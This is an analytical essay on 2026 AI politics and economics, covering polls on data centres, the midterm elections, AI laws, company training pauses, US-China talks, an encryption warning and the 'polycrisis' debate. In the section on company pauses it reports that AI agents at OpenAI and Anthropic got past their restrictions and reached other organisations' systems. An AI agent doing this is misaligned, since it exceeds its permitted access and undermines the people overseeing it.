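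The table also includes the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* survey of 3,200 adults and a broader question about the pace of AI. Labow (2026) reports on that question for the polling centre AP-NORC in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | Favour or oppose building AI data centres in your area? | 71% oppose |
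| Annenberg | February–March | Support, oppose or neither: new data centres in your area? | 49% oppose |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | Same question | 61% oppose |
| University of Virginia | – | Favour or oppose a new local data centre to support AI? | 65% oppose |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly |

The 12-point rise in Annenberg's surveys is the best evidence that opposition to local data centres grew, because the question stayed the same. General views of AI barely changed between the two surveys, with about four in ten people in each expecting it to harm the country over the next decade. Frequent AI users were much less pessimistic about that than people who never used it, yet 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users.

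The answers to Gallup's follow-up questions in April suggest the same. Half of opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, mainly water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most supporters hoped for jobs.

Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) told AP-NORC that AI is developing too quickly. They may be worried about jobs, safety or fake videos, and AP-NORC didn't ask what they would give up for a slower pace, so the result shows widespread worry more clearly than support for any particular policy.

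### How much AI moved votes in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Television advertisements about data centres had cost $380 million, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Candidates from both parties had campaigned against data centres or backed away from them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025 but endorsed restrictions before the vote. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium. Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat who had also called for a moratorium, won the governorship of Georgia, which Republicans had held for more than two decades.

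In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted after running advertisements that called him "the face of data centers in Ohio". A Republican campaign committee had warned in an internal memo that data centres were hurting Husted more than anything else in the race. The committee had seen private polling, but it also had a reason to blame something other than the party's own record. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups funded by supporters of faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories.

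Opposition to data centres was clearest in local votes. Voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 referendums KSL counted. A ban won 82% of the vote in Alhambra, California, and 77% in Edgewater, Florida. A measure usually reaches the ballot only where residents or officials already object, so these towns were not a random sample. The national polls suggest that many other towns would have voted the same way, but by smaller margins.

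Linking those local votes to the result in Congress is harder. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records strongly in favour of AI. But Republicans in Congress tend to lean that way, at least on data centres. Suppose 80% of the Republicans in closely fought seats were strong supporters of AI. If their views on AI made no difference, 13 or more of the 15 losers would still be strong supporters about 40% of the time. Newsweek doesn't compare the losers with Republicans who held on to similar seats, which would be the useful comparison.

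In exit polls, how important AI appears to voters depends on the question. An NBC poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports a figure above half. But voters could call several issues major, and when CBS News (2026) asked them to choose one, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

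The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters, also points to prices and to Trump himself. About two-thirds of voters said his policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voted for a Democrat in their House race, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Together, these shares mean that about 53% of all voters both blamed his policies and voted for a Democrat, so any other issue could explain few Democratic votes alone. But people who already dislike a president also tend to blame him for the economy, so this figure overstates the effect of prices. About four in ten voters said their vote was meant to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). That makes it hard to accept the view of Aidan Yao, an investment strategist at Amundi,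 that the election was more a referendum on AI than on Trump.

AI was only part of the reason a Republican senator lost in South Carolina. Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham after running advertisements about "Data Center Darline", and Graham had received $4.5 million from the AI industry. But about six in ten voters there said that Graham, whom Trump had chosen to fill her late brother's seat, lacked the experience for the job.

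Opposition to data centres was also too widespread to divide the parties neatly. Most Republicans told CBS News that they didn't want one nearby, but most of them still voted Republican. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

AI may still have decided a few close races. If 2% of voters switched from one party to the other because of data centres, the margin would move by four points. Exit polls can't measure an effect that small. They also can't fully separate AI from the cost of living, because some voters blamed data centres for their electricity bills. Inflation, corruption and Trump's unpopularity explain the national result much better, and AI probably contributed most in states such as Ohio and Texas, where candidates made it a main theme.

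### Slow laws and fast promises

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits of AI developers from 2028, about 18 months later. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, 18 months is five doublings:

2^(18/3.6) = 2^5 = 32

A model's time horizon would grow from one working week to 32 weeks before the first audit.

This comparison is suggestive at best. The doubling time comes from tasks with clear answers and may not hold until 2028. A duty to let auditors in stays relevant as models improve, unlike a rule about one particular model. Some of the delay is useful, because developers need time to prepare and there are few qualified auditors. Companies also often change their behaviour before a law takes effect. The gap matters most if a serious harm becomes possible during those 18 months and no other rule covers it.

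Lawmakers can also move faster when they choose to. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect three months after the governor signed it in September 2025. New York's comparable law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq.

The European Union has postponed parts of its AI Act, which it passed in 2024. The act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Many of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July delayed them to December 2027, The National Law Review reported. Duties for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028, a year later than planned. EU officials had argued that companies couldn't comply without detailed technical standards, which weren't ready.

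The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A voluntary agreement can take effect immediately, but no court can enforce this one, and a company under commercial pressure can interpret it loosely.

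In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 58% of Republicans. Stronger rules have public support, but Trump can veto bills passed by the new Democratic majorities, which take office in January 2027, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Company pauses and the calls to slow down

During tests and training in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic several times got past their restrictions and reached other organisations' computer systems. Both companies stopped some of their work in response:

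- OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In late September, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.
- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

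The pauses cost money and delayed products, so they were more than publicity. But they were short and had no visible effect on measured progress. ECI scores rise by about 15 points a year, so a two-week halt would reduce gains by roughly 0.6 points, far less than the uncertainty in any score. Anthropic still set a new record in November.

The incidents also made slowing down a respectable position inside the industry. AI company employees backed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. According to Zvi, Amodei listed five things AI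 legislation should include in a second essay and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards them.

Using outside evaluators is the easiest of these proposals to carry out because one company can start alone. But evaluators would not slow AI development by themselves, and METR's stay at Anthropic showed that a company can still withhold the most important evidence from the public. Coordination between companies would do more, but each has an incentive to keep going while the others pause. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree to, which is one reason to want legislation.

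*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that China would gain an advantage. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead American companies are. If they lead by nine months and paused alone, they would still be three months ahead after a six-month pause but behind after a year. A slowdown that China joined would avoid this problem, but each side would need a way to check the other's data centres.

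Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Voluntary delay works when a company can see a danger before release and would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. It works less well for accidents during training, or when a rival gains customers by releasing first.

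Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia reinstated under pressure from Trump, has long disagreed with Amodei. In June 2025 he objected to the idea that AI was so dangerous that only a few companies should build it, and argued that open development was safer. His warning about a few companies is fair, since large developers can meet expensive rules more easily than small ones. Both men have money at stake, because Nvidia sells more chips when development is fast and widespread, while Anthropic would benefit from rules that its smaller competitors struggle to follow.

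The public puts less weight on competing with China on AI than Trump does. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority, but slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

### Talking to China while restricting its chips

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

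An incident channel is modest but useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before anyone treated it as an attack. It doesn't limit what either country builds, and it depends on each government quickly learning what its own companies' agents have done.

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow China's progress by restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The policy has wavered, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Yet in August 2026, Nvidia was still assuming no data-centre sales to China in its next quarter, according to HotHardware.

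Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had cost Nvidia sales and encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the effect he describes is plausible. A shortage of chips makes it harder for Chinese developers to train and run large models in the short run, but over time it gives Chinese chip makers guaranteed customers. Controls also can't stop a developer from training a model on a stronger model's answers, and smugglers may get around them, as investigators suspect in the Megaspeed case.

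The controls and the dialogue can coexist, as trade restrictions and arms talks did during the Cold War. They would conflict if the United States wanted China to join a slowdown, because Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the slowdown was meant to preserve the American lead.

### The warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies published a joint statement on the National Security Agency's website. They wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use", but that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. They urged industry and government to upgrade their systems quickly.

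Encryption protects bank logins, messages and power grids with mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a secret key. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of the problems in common use, so governments were already planning to move to "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different problems. In June, Trump signed an order that gives US agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*.

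A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca explains why officials act before anyone can break the codes. Data is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until someone can break it

Attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later. If a file must stay secret for ten years and replacing the encryption takes nine, the old encryption has to hold for 19 years. Officials can estimate progress towards a quantum computer that could break it by watching the hardware. But an AI model could find a mathematical shortcut with no warning, and that possibility makes it much harder to predict how long the old encryption will hold.

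The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their move immediately. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and four other companies supported the government's push. She quotes a cryptography researcher, Edoardo Persichetti, who was surprised by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare".

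The agencies did not say which methods were affected, which caused confusion. According to Zvi, Cloudflare's chief executive hinted that there were worse things than cracking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly. Anthropic said its own results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

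Engadget reports that models from Anthropic and others had made significant progress against "structured lattice" cryptography. This complicates the official advice, because two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on structured lattices. The agencies still recommend moving to the new standards, so they presumably consider them sound, and progress against a method can fall far short of breaking it. But organisations would be wise to install systems that let them switch encryption methods without a full rebuild, in case a later discovery weakens the replacement too.

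The episode is some of the best support for Trump's argument about China. American companies made the discoveries and told their government, whereas a hostile state that found them first might have kept them secret. Zvi, who favours stricter rules, also thinks the consequences could have been frightening without a large American lead. Yet replacing encryption across banks, hospitals and power grids takes years however fast AI develops, and each further advance leaves less time to finish.

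## Judging whether these strains form one crisis

In 2026 young people struggled to find office jobs, AI shares fell, voters turned against data centres, and war pushed up the price of oil. These strains form a single crisis only if they make one another worse. Strains can coincide without being connected. If five independent strains each flare up in one year out of five, at least two will flare up together in about one year out of four.

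### Where the idea of a polycrisis comes from

The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern introduced the word "polycrisis" in 1993. They saw the main danger in how the world's problems depended on one another rather than in any single threat. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, borrowed the word in 2016. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2023), the historian Adam Tooze recalled that Juncker was facing Greek debt, Russia's first attack on Ukraine, the approach of Brexit and refugees from Syria.

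The word "polycrisis" became popular after Tooze (2022), in *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*, applied it to the pandemic, extreme weather and war. One of his examples is the bond market panic that brought down a British government that autumn. Traders were already nervous because the government faced a huge bill for energy subsidies and the Bank of England was determined to reduce its holdings of bonds bought during the pandemic.

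AI isn't among the shocks that Tooze lists, and ChatGPT came out a month later. *An Introduction* (Mackenzie and Sahay, 2022) describes how debt, energy and war were already interacting. Europe and the richer countries of East Asia were bidding against each other for gas, and Pakistan and Bangladesh suffered blackouts. AI didn't start these strains, though it may have worsened them since then.

Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, turned the idea into a theory of causes. A stress is a slow process that weakens a system, such as rising debt. A trigger is a sudden event that pushes the weakened system into crisis. In 2008, risky mortgage investments were a stress, and the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger. Crises in different systems can then connect in three main ways:

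- A common stress weakens several systems. An ageing population, for example, strains both hospitals and the economy.
- A domino effect carries a crisis from one system to another, as when government spending during the pandemic triggered inflation.
- A feedback loop runs in both directions. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, and overwhelmed hospitals make the pandemic worse.

Feedback can also dampen a crisis, but Lawrence and colleagues consider reinforcing feedback the real danger. They list AI among the forces changing the world's information system, with unclear consequences.

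By their strict definition, a crisis must be sudden and must seriously harm many people within a short time. By this standard, even the Cuban missile crisis was only the risk of a crisis. The slow fall in hiring of young people would count as a stress, and a change of majority in Congress would not be a crisis.

### Objections to the word

Palley (2026), in *Capitalism and the polycrisis*, accepts that there is a polycrisis but thinks Tooze's account of it hides the cause. He prefers a "bad barrel" explanation, in which capitalism produces all the crises, to a "bad apples" one, in which separate crises happen to aggravate one another. He counts AI and robotics as one of six crises, alongside economic instability, inequality, the drift towards fascism, militarism and ecological damage.

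If Palley is right, AI spending and inequality could rise together without either causing the other. But we still need a more specific mechanism than capitalism to explain why hiring fell for 22-year-old programmers and not for 40-year-olds, and why it fell in this decade.

Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in taz's *Polykrisen und Polytunity* that the idea of a polycrisis presents a Western view as a global one. She says it makes breakdowns look like natural disasters, when they stem from a worldview that treats progress as control over nature and over other peoples. She prefers the term "polytunity", meaning a chance to redesign institutions while the old order is failing. Her criticism of a Western viewpoint also applies to the evidence on AI, since nearly all the data on jobs, markets and votes come from the United States.

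Tooze himself later wrote in his newsletter, Chartbook, that "polycrisis" no longer seemed so apt to describe the general scene. The activist Jeremy Brecher disagrees in ZNetwork, where he calls the polycrisis "alive and well" and blames Donald Trump for making it much worse. His list of its basic dynamics includes wars, arms races, economic nationalism and global warming, but not AI.

### Four questions for each link

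Four questions help to separate interaction from coincidence:

- Is there a mechanism, a series of steps by which one strain could worsen the other?
- Did the supposed cause come first, with a plausible delay?
- How large is the effect compared with the whole change?
- What would have happened without AI?

A convincing mechanism isn't enough to show that these strains form one crisis, because the effect it predicts may not occur. Brecher notes that many people expected Trump's tariffs to severely damage Chinese exports, but those exports rose substantially over the following year. Expert opinion isn't enough either. Lawrence and colleagues point out that the World Economic Forum's maps of global risks show which risks experts expect to appear together, not which ones cause the others.

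A polycrisis also requires extra harm from the combination:

extra harm = harm from both together − harm from A alone − harm from B alone

Suppose a market crash and an oil shock would each cost an economy $100 billion on their own. If the two together cost $250 billion, their interaction accounts for the extra $50 billion. If they cost $200 billion, the interaction adds nothing and the country has two separate crises at once. No study discussed here has estimated the cost of such an interaction for AI.

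The table applies the four questions to five links.

| Link | Mechanism | Timing | Size | Without AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI reduces jobs | Firms hire fewer beginners | Partly fits; junior hiring began to fall before ChatGPT | Employment up to 19% lower for young workers in exposed jobs, little change for others | Remote work might have caused much of the gap | Moderate |
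| AI investment shakes markets | Share prices depend on future AI revenue | Fits | US shares lost about 11% in autumn 2026 | Higher interest rates would still have hurt shares | Strong for AI companies, weak for the wider economy |
| Data centres move votes | Residents fear for water and electricity bills | Fits; opposition grew during 2026 | Large in local referendums, probably small nationally | Prices and Trump's unpopularity would still have hurt Republicans | Strong locally, weak nationally |
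| Votes reduce investment | Bans and permit freezes block building | Too early to tell | No visible cut in national spending plans | Other obstacles, such as grid connections, would still delay projects | Weak |
| Market falls slow AI | Developers struggle to raise money | Too early to tell | No slowdown in test scores | Not applicable | Plausible but untested |

The first three links are domino effects, in which AI affects something else, and the evidence for them is reasonable but uneven. A loop also needs effects that return to AI, and the evidence for those is the weakest. Both return links, from votes and from markets, would slow AI down. The evidence so far therefore shows AI adding to several strains, but not a self-reinforcing crisis with AI at its centre.

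Some of the year's worst strains began elsewhere:

| Strain | Origin | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive oil and inflation | War in the Middle East | Raised interest rates, which made AI companies' distant profits less valuable |
| New tariffs | US trade policy | Worried investors who were already selling AI shares |
| Nvidia scandal | The conduct of its chief executive | Deepened the fall in AI shares |

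War and tariffs would have caused harm even without an AI boom. The Nvidia scandal is a mixed case. AI had nothing to do with Jensen Huang's affairs, but one executive's resignation could shake the whole market only because investors had staked so much on AI. In Lawrence and colleagues' terms, the boom was the stress and the scandal was a trigger.

### A scenario in which AI succeeds and the economy fails

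The best-known argument that the strains will converge is a piece of fiction. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), also known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", appeared on 22 February. Citrini, an investment research firm, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The text poses as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak of October 2026. The slump develops in five steps:

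1. AI agents learn to do office work, and companies cut staff. Profits and share prices rise at first.
2. Office workers lose their jobs or take worse-paid ones, and spend less. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3–4%.
3. Companies that sell to these consumers lose revenue and buy more AI to protect their profits, which leads to more job cuts.
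4. Software companies default on private loans, because customers with fewer staff need fewer licences and can build their own tools. Life insurers hold many of these loans, so the losses reach ordinary savers.
5. Even people with excellent credit records struggle to pay their mortgages. Tax receipts fall just as more people need help.

India also suffers, because its IT services exports depend on programmers who cost less than American ones, and AI agents cost even less.

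Citrini Research calls this a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake". Technically it is a positive feedback loop, because each round strengthens the next.

Citrini Research argues that a slump, which would normally slow investment in AI too, could instead give companies a reason to buy more of it. In its example, a company that spends $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI cuts staff costs to $70 million and raises AI spending to $20 million. Its total costs fall by $15 million even though its AI budget has quadrupled.

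Half of the $30 million the workers lost goes to AI suppliers, and the other half goes to shareholders or, through lower prices, to customers. Suppose the workers used to spend 90 cents of every dollar, or $27 million. If the new recipients spend or invest only half of what they gain, demand falls by $12 million. If they also spend or invest 90 cents of every dollar, demand doesn't fall. The scenario therefore depends on how much of the gain the recipients spend or invest.

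According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities attacked this point, arguing that the slump would require labour income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend nothing. This claim is too strong, because the example still produces a slump, though a smaller one, when the recipients spend half of what they receive. But Citadel is right that profits don't vanish from the economy. It also noted that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier, whereas in the scenario AI is already displacing office workers by then.

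A milder outcome is also possible. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Such a pause would strain politics for decades without a financial collapse. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* starts from Citrini's premise and reaches the opposite conclusion, so a scenario's internal consistency is weak evidence that it will happen.

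### How markets reacted, and what has happened since

On Monday 23 February, the day after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

The essay only partly explains the market's fall. Over the weekend Trump had raised his newest tariff from 10% to 15%, and tension with Iran was growing. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) links IBM's 13.1% fall to new coding tools from Anthropic. Asset managers such as KKR and Blackstone also fell, but Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* traces their troubles to news the previous week that a rival, Blue Owl, was restricting withdrawals. Investors had also been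 selling shares in companies that AI might hurt before the essay appeared. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February.

The clearest sign of the essay's influence is the 7.2% fall in shares of American Express, which the essay names as a victim. Trading Economics links the fall to research warning of AI job losses.

By December 2026, parts of the scenario looked accurate. The S&P 500 peaked in October, profits rose, and pay mostly lagged behind inflation. But in the scenario, the yield on ten-year US government bonds begins falling from 4.3% to 3.2% in late 2026 because investors expect weak spending. The actual yield was above 5% in early December because investors feared inflation. Unemployment was only 4.0%, but that doesn't refute the scenario, since its mass job losses come in 2027.

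### Losing influence without a crash

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower convergence that requires neither a financial crisis nor a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies and states need their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of national income.

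If AI did most of the work, less money would flow to workers, and strikes and boycotts would lose their force. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and favorable laws would make them wealthier. Normally politics can correct the economy and public opinion can correct politics, but in this case all three would weaken at once.

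People might not notice that they are losing influence, because they could be growing richer at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't meet their basic needs even as the economy grows.

Labour's share of income is one of the first places to look for such a change, but sources disagree about its history. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been remarkably stable for over a century, while Citrini Research says it fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024. If it was already falling before language models existed, a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

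Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this kind of scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. It shows people moving towards catastrophe without the serious opposition that real societies produce when they argue, organise and resist. The midterms support his criticism, because political groups with AI money struggled to win and towns voted to block data centres.

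Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as AI takes over more work. People still did nearly all the work in 2026, so the elections show that voters can push back now, but not that they could still do so after losing their economic importance.

Jedlička adds that expectations can cause harm before the technology does. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, a company that expects AI to replace junior staff may stop training them before any model can do their jobs. An effect could therefore appear before the capability that people blame for it, which complicates the timing.

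### Time to adapt, cheaper debt and life after a bust

Slow adoption is the simplest reason the strains might stay manageable. Citadel expects AI to spread along an S-shaped curve, as earlier technologies did, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology implies something similar. If 3% of an occupation's workers retire or leave each year and nobody replaces them, the occupation shrinks by 6% in two years and 26% in ten, without any dismissals. Slow change therefore protects people who already have jobs, but fewer young people get hired.

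Citadel also expects the cost of computing to slow automation. If companies automated office work very quickly, demand for chips would push up chip prices until people were cheaper for some tasks. The rise in chip rents in spring 2026 fits this argument. But the cost of any given AI ability has been falling fast, so computing costs may not slow automation for long.

Productivity gains could ease existing strains. If each worker produces more, companies can raise pay without raising prices as much. Faster growth also makes public debt easier to carry. For a government whose budget balances before interest payments,

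next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate)

Both rates include inflation. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP and pays 5% interest while the economy grows 4% a year.

| Productivity gain from AI | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 110% of GDP |
| Acemoglu's estimate, 0.66% over the decade | 109% of GDP |
| Aghion and Bunel's estimate, 0.68 points a year | 103% of GDP |

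The benefit would remove most of the increase under the higher estimate but hardly matter under the lower one. But the Bank of England warned in November that AI investment may be raising interest rates worldwide. If that investment raised this government's rate by 0.68 points, it would cancel the benefit even under the higher estimate. The building boom also has to be paid for now, while most of the productivity gains would come later.

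In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez describes five technological revolutions since 1771: the first factories, railways, steel and electricity, cars and oil, and computers. In each, investors poured money into the new technology for two or three decades, and the boom often ended in a mania and a crash. Wider benefits followed once governments and companies had built institutions suited to the technology. Britain's railway mania collapsed in the 1840s, but the tracks remained and trade grew around them.

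Her account is only partly reassuring. The good years don't follow automatically, and the United States took more than a decade to reach them after the crash of 1929. Perez has also argued that AI is part of the computer revolution rather than a new one. If so, the pattern may not repeat. An AI bust might also leave less of lasting use than railway busts did. Railway tracks lasted for decades, and a data centre's buildings and power lines might too, but its servers would need replacing much sooner.

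### How a financial crisis could slow AI

A crash would hurt people, but it could also ease some of the other strains. Lenders would demand higher interest, developers would order fewer chips, and training compute would grow more slowly. Fewer new data centres would put less pressure on electricity supplies and anger fewer residents.

If each trip round a feedback loop sends back half of the previous effect, a reinforcing loop doubles the original shock, while a dampening loop shrinks it by a third. The links from markets and votes back to AI appear to be dampening.

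A crash would slow AI progress only gradually and partly, because companies would probably finish data centres that were almost ready and researchers would keep finding better methods. It could also hit small developers hardest and leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies, which would worsen the concentration of power that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Citrini's example of the company that cuts staff to buy AI is a reason to doubt that a recession would slow AI's advance. Spending by such companies could keep existing data centres busy through one. But someone has to fund new data centres years before customers pay to use them, and borrowers such as CoreWeave depend on lenders' confidence.

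Slower progress in frontier AI might not protect jobs, because employers have yet to make full use of the models they already have. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most US losses of routine jobs since the 1980s had come during or around recessions, when companies were already cutting staff. A financial crash could therefore slow the development of AI while speeding up its use to replace workers.
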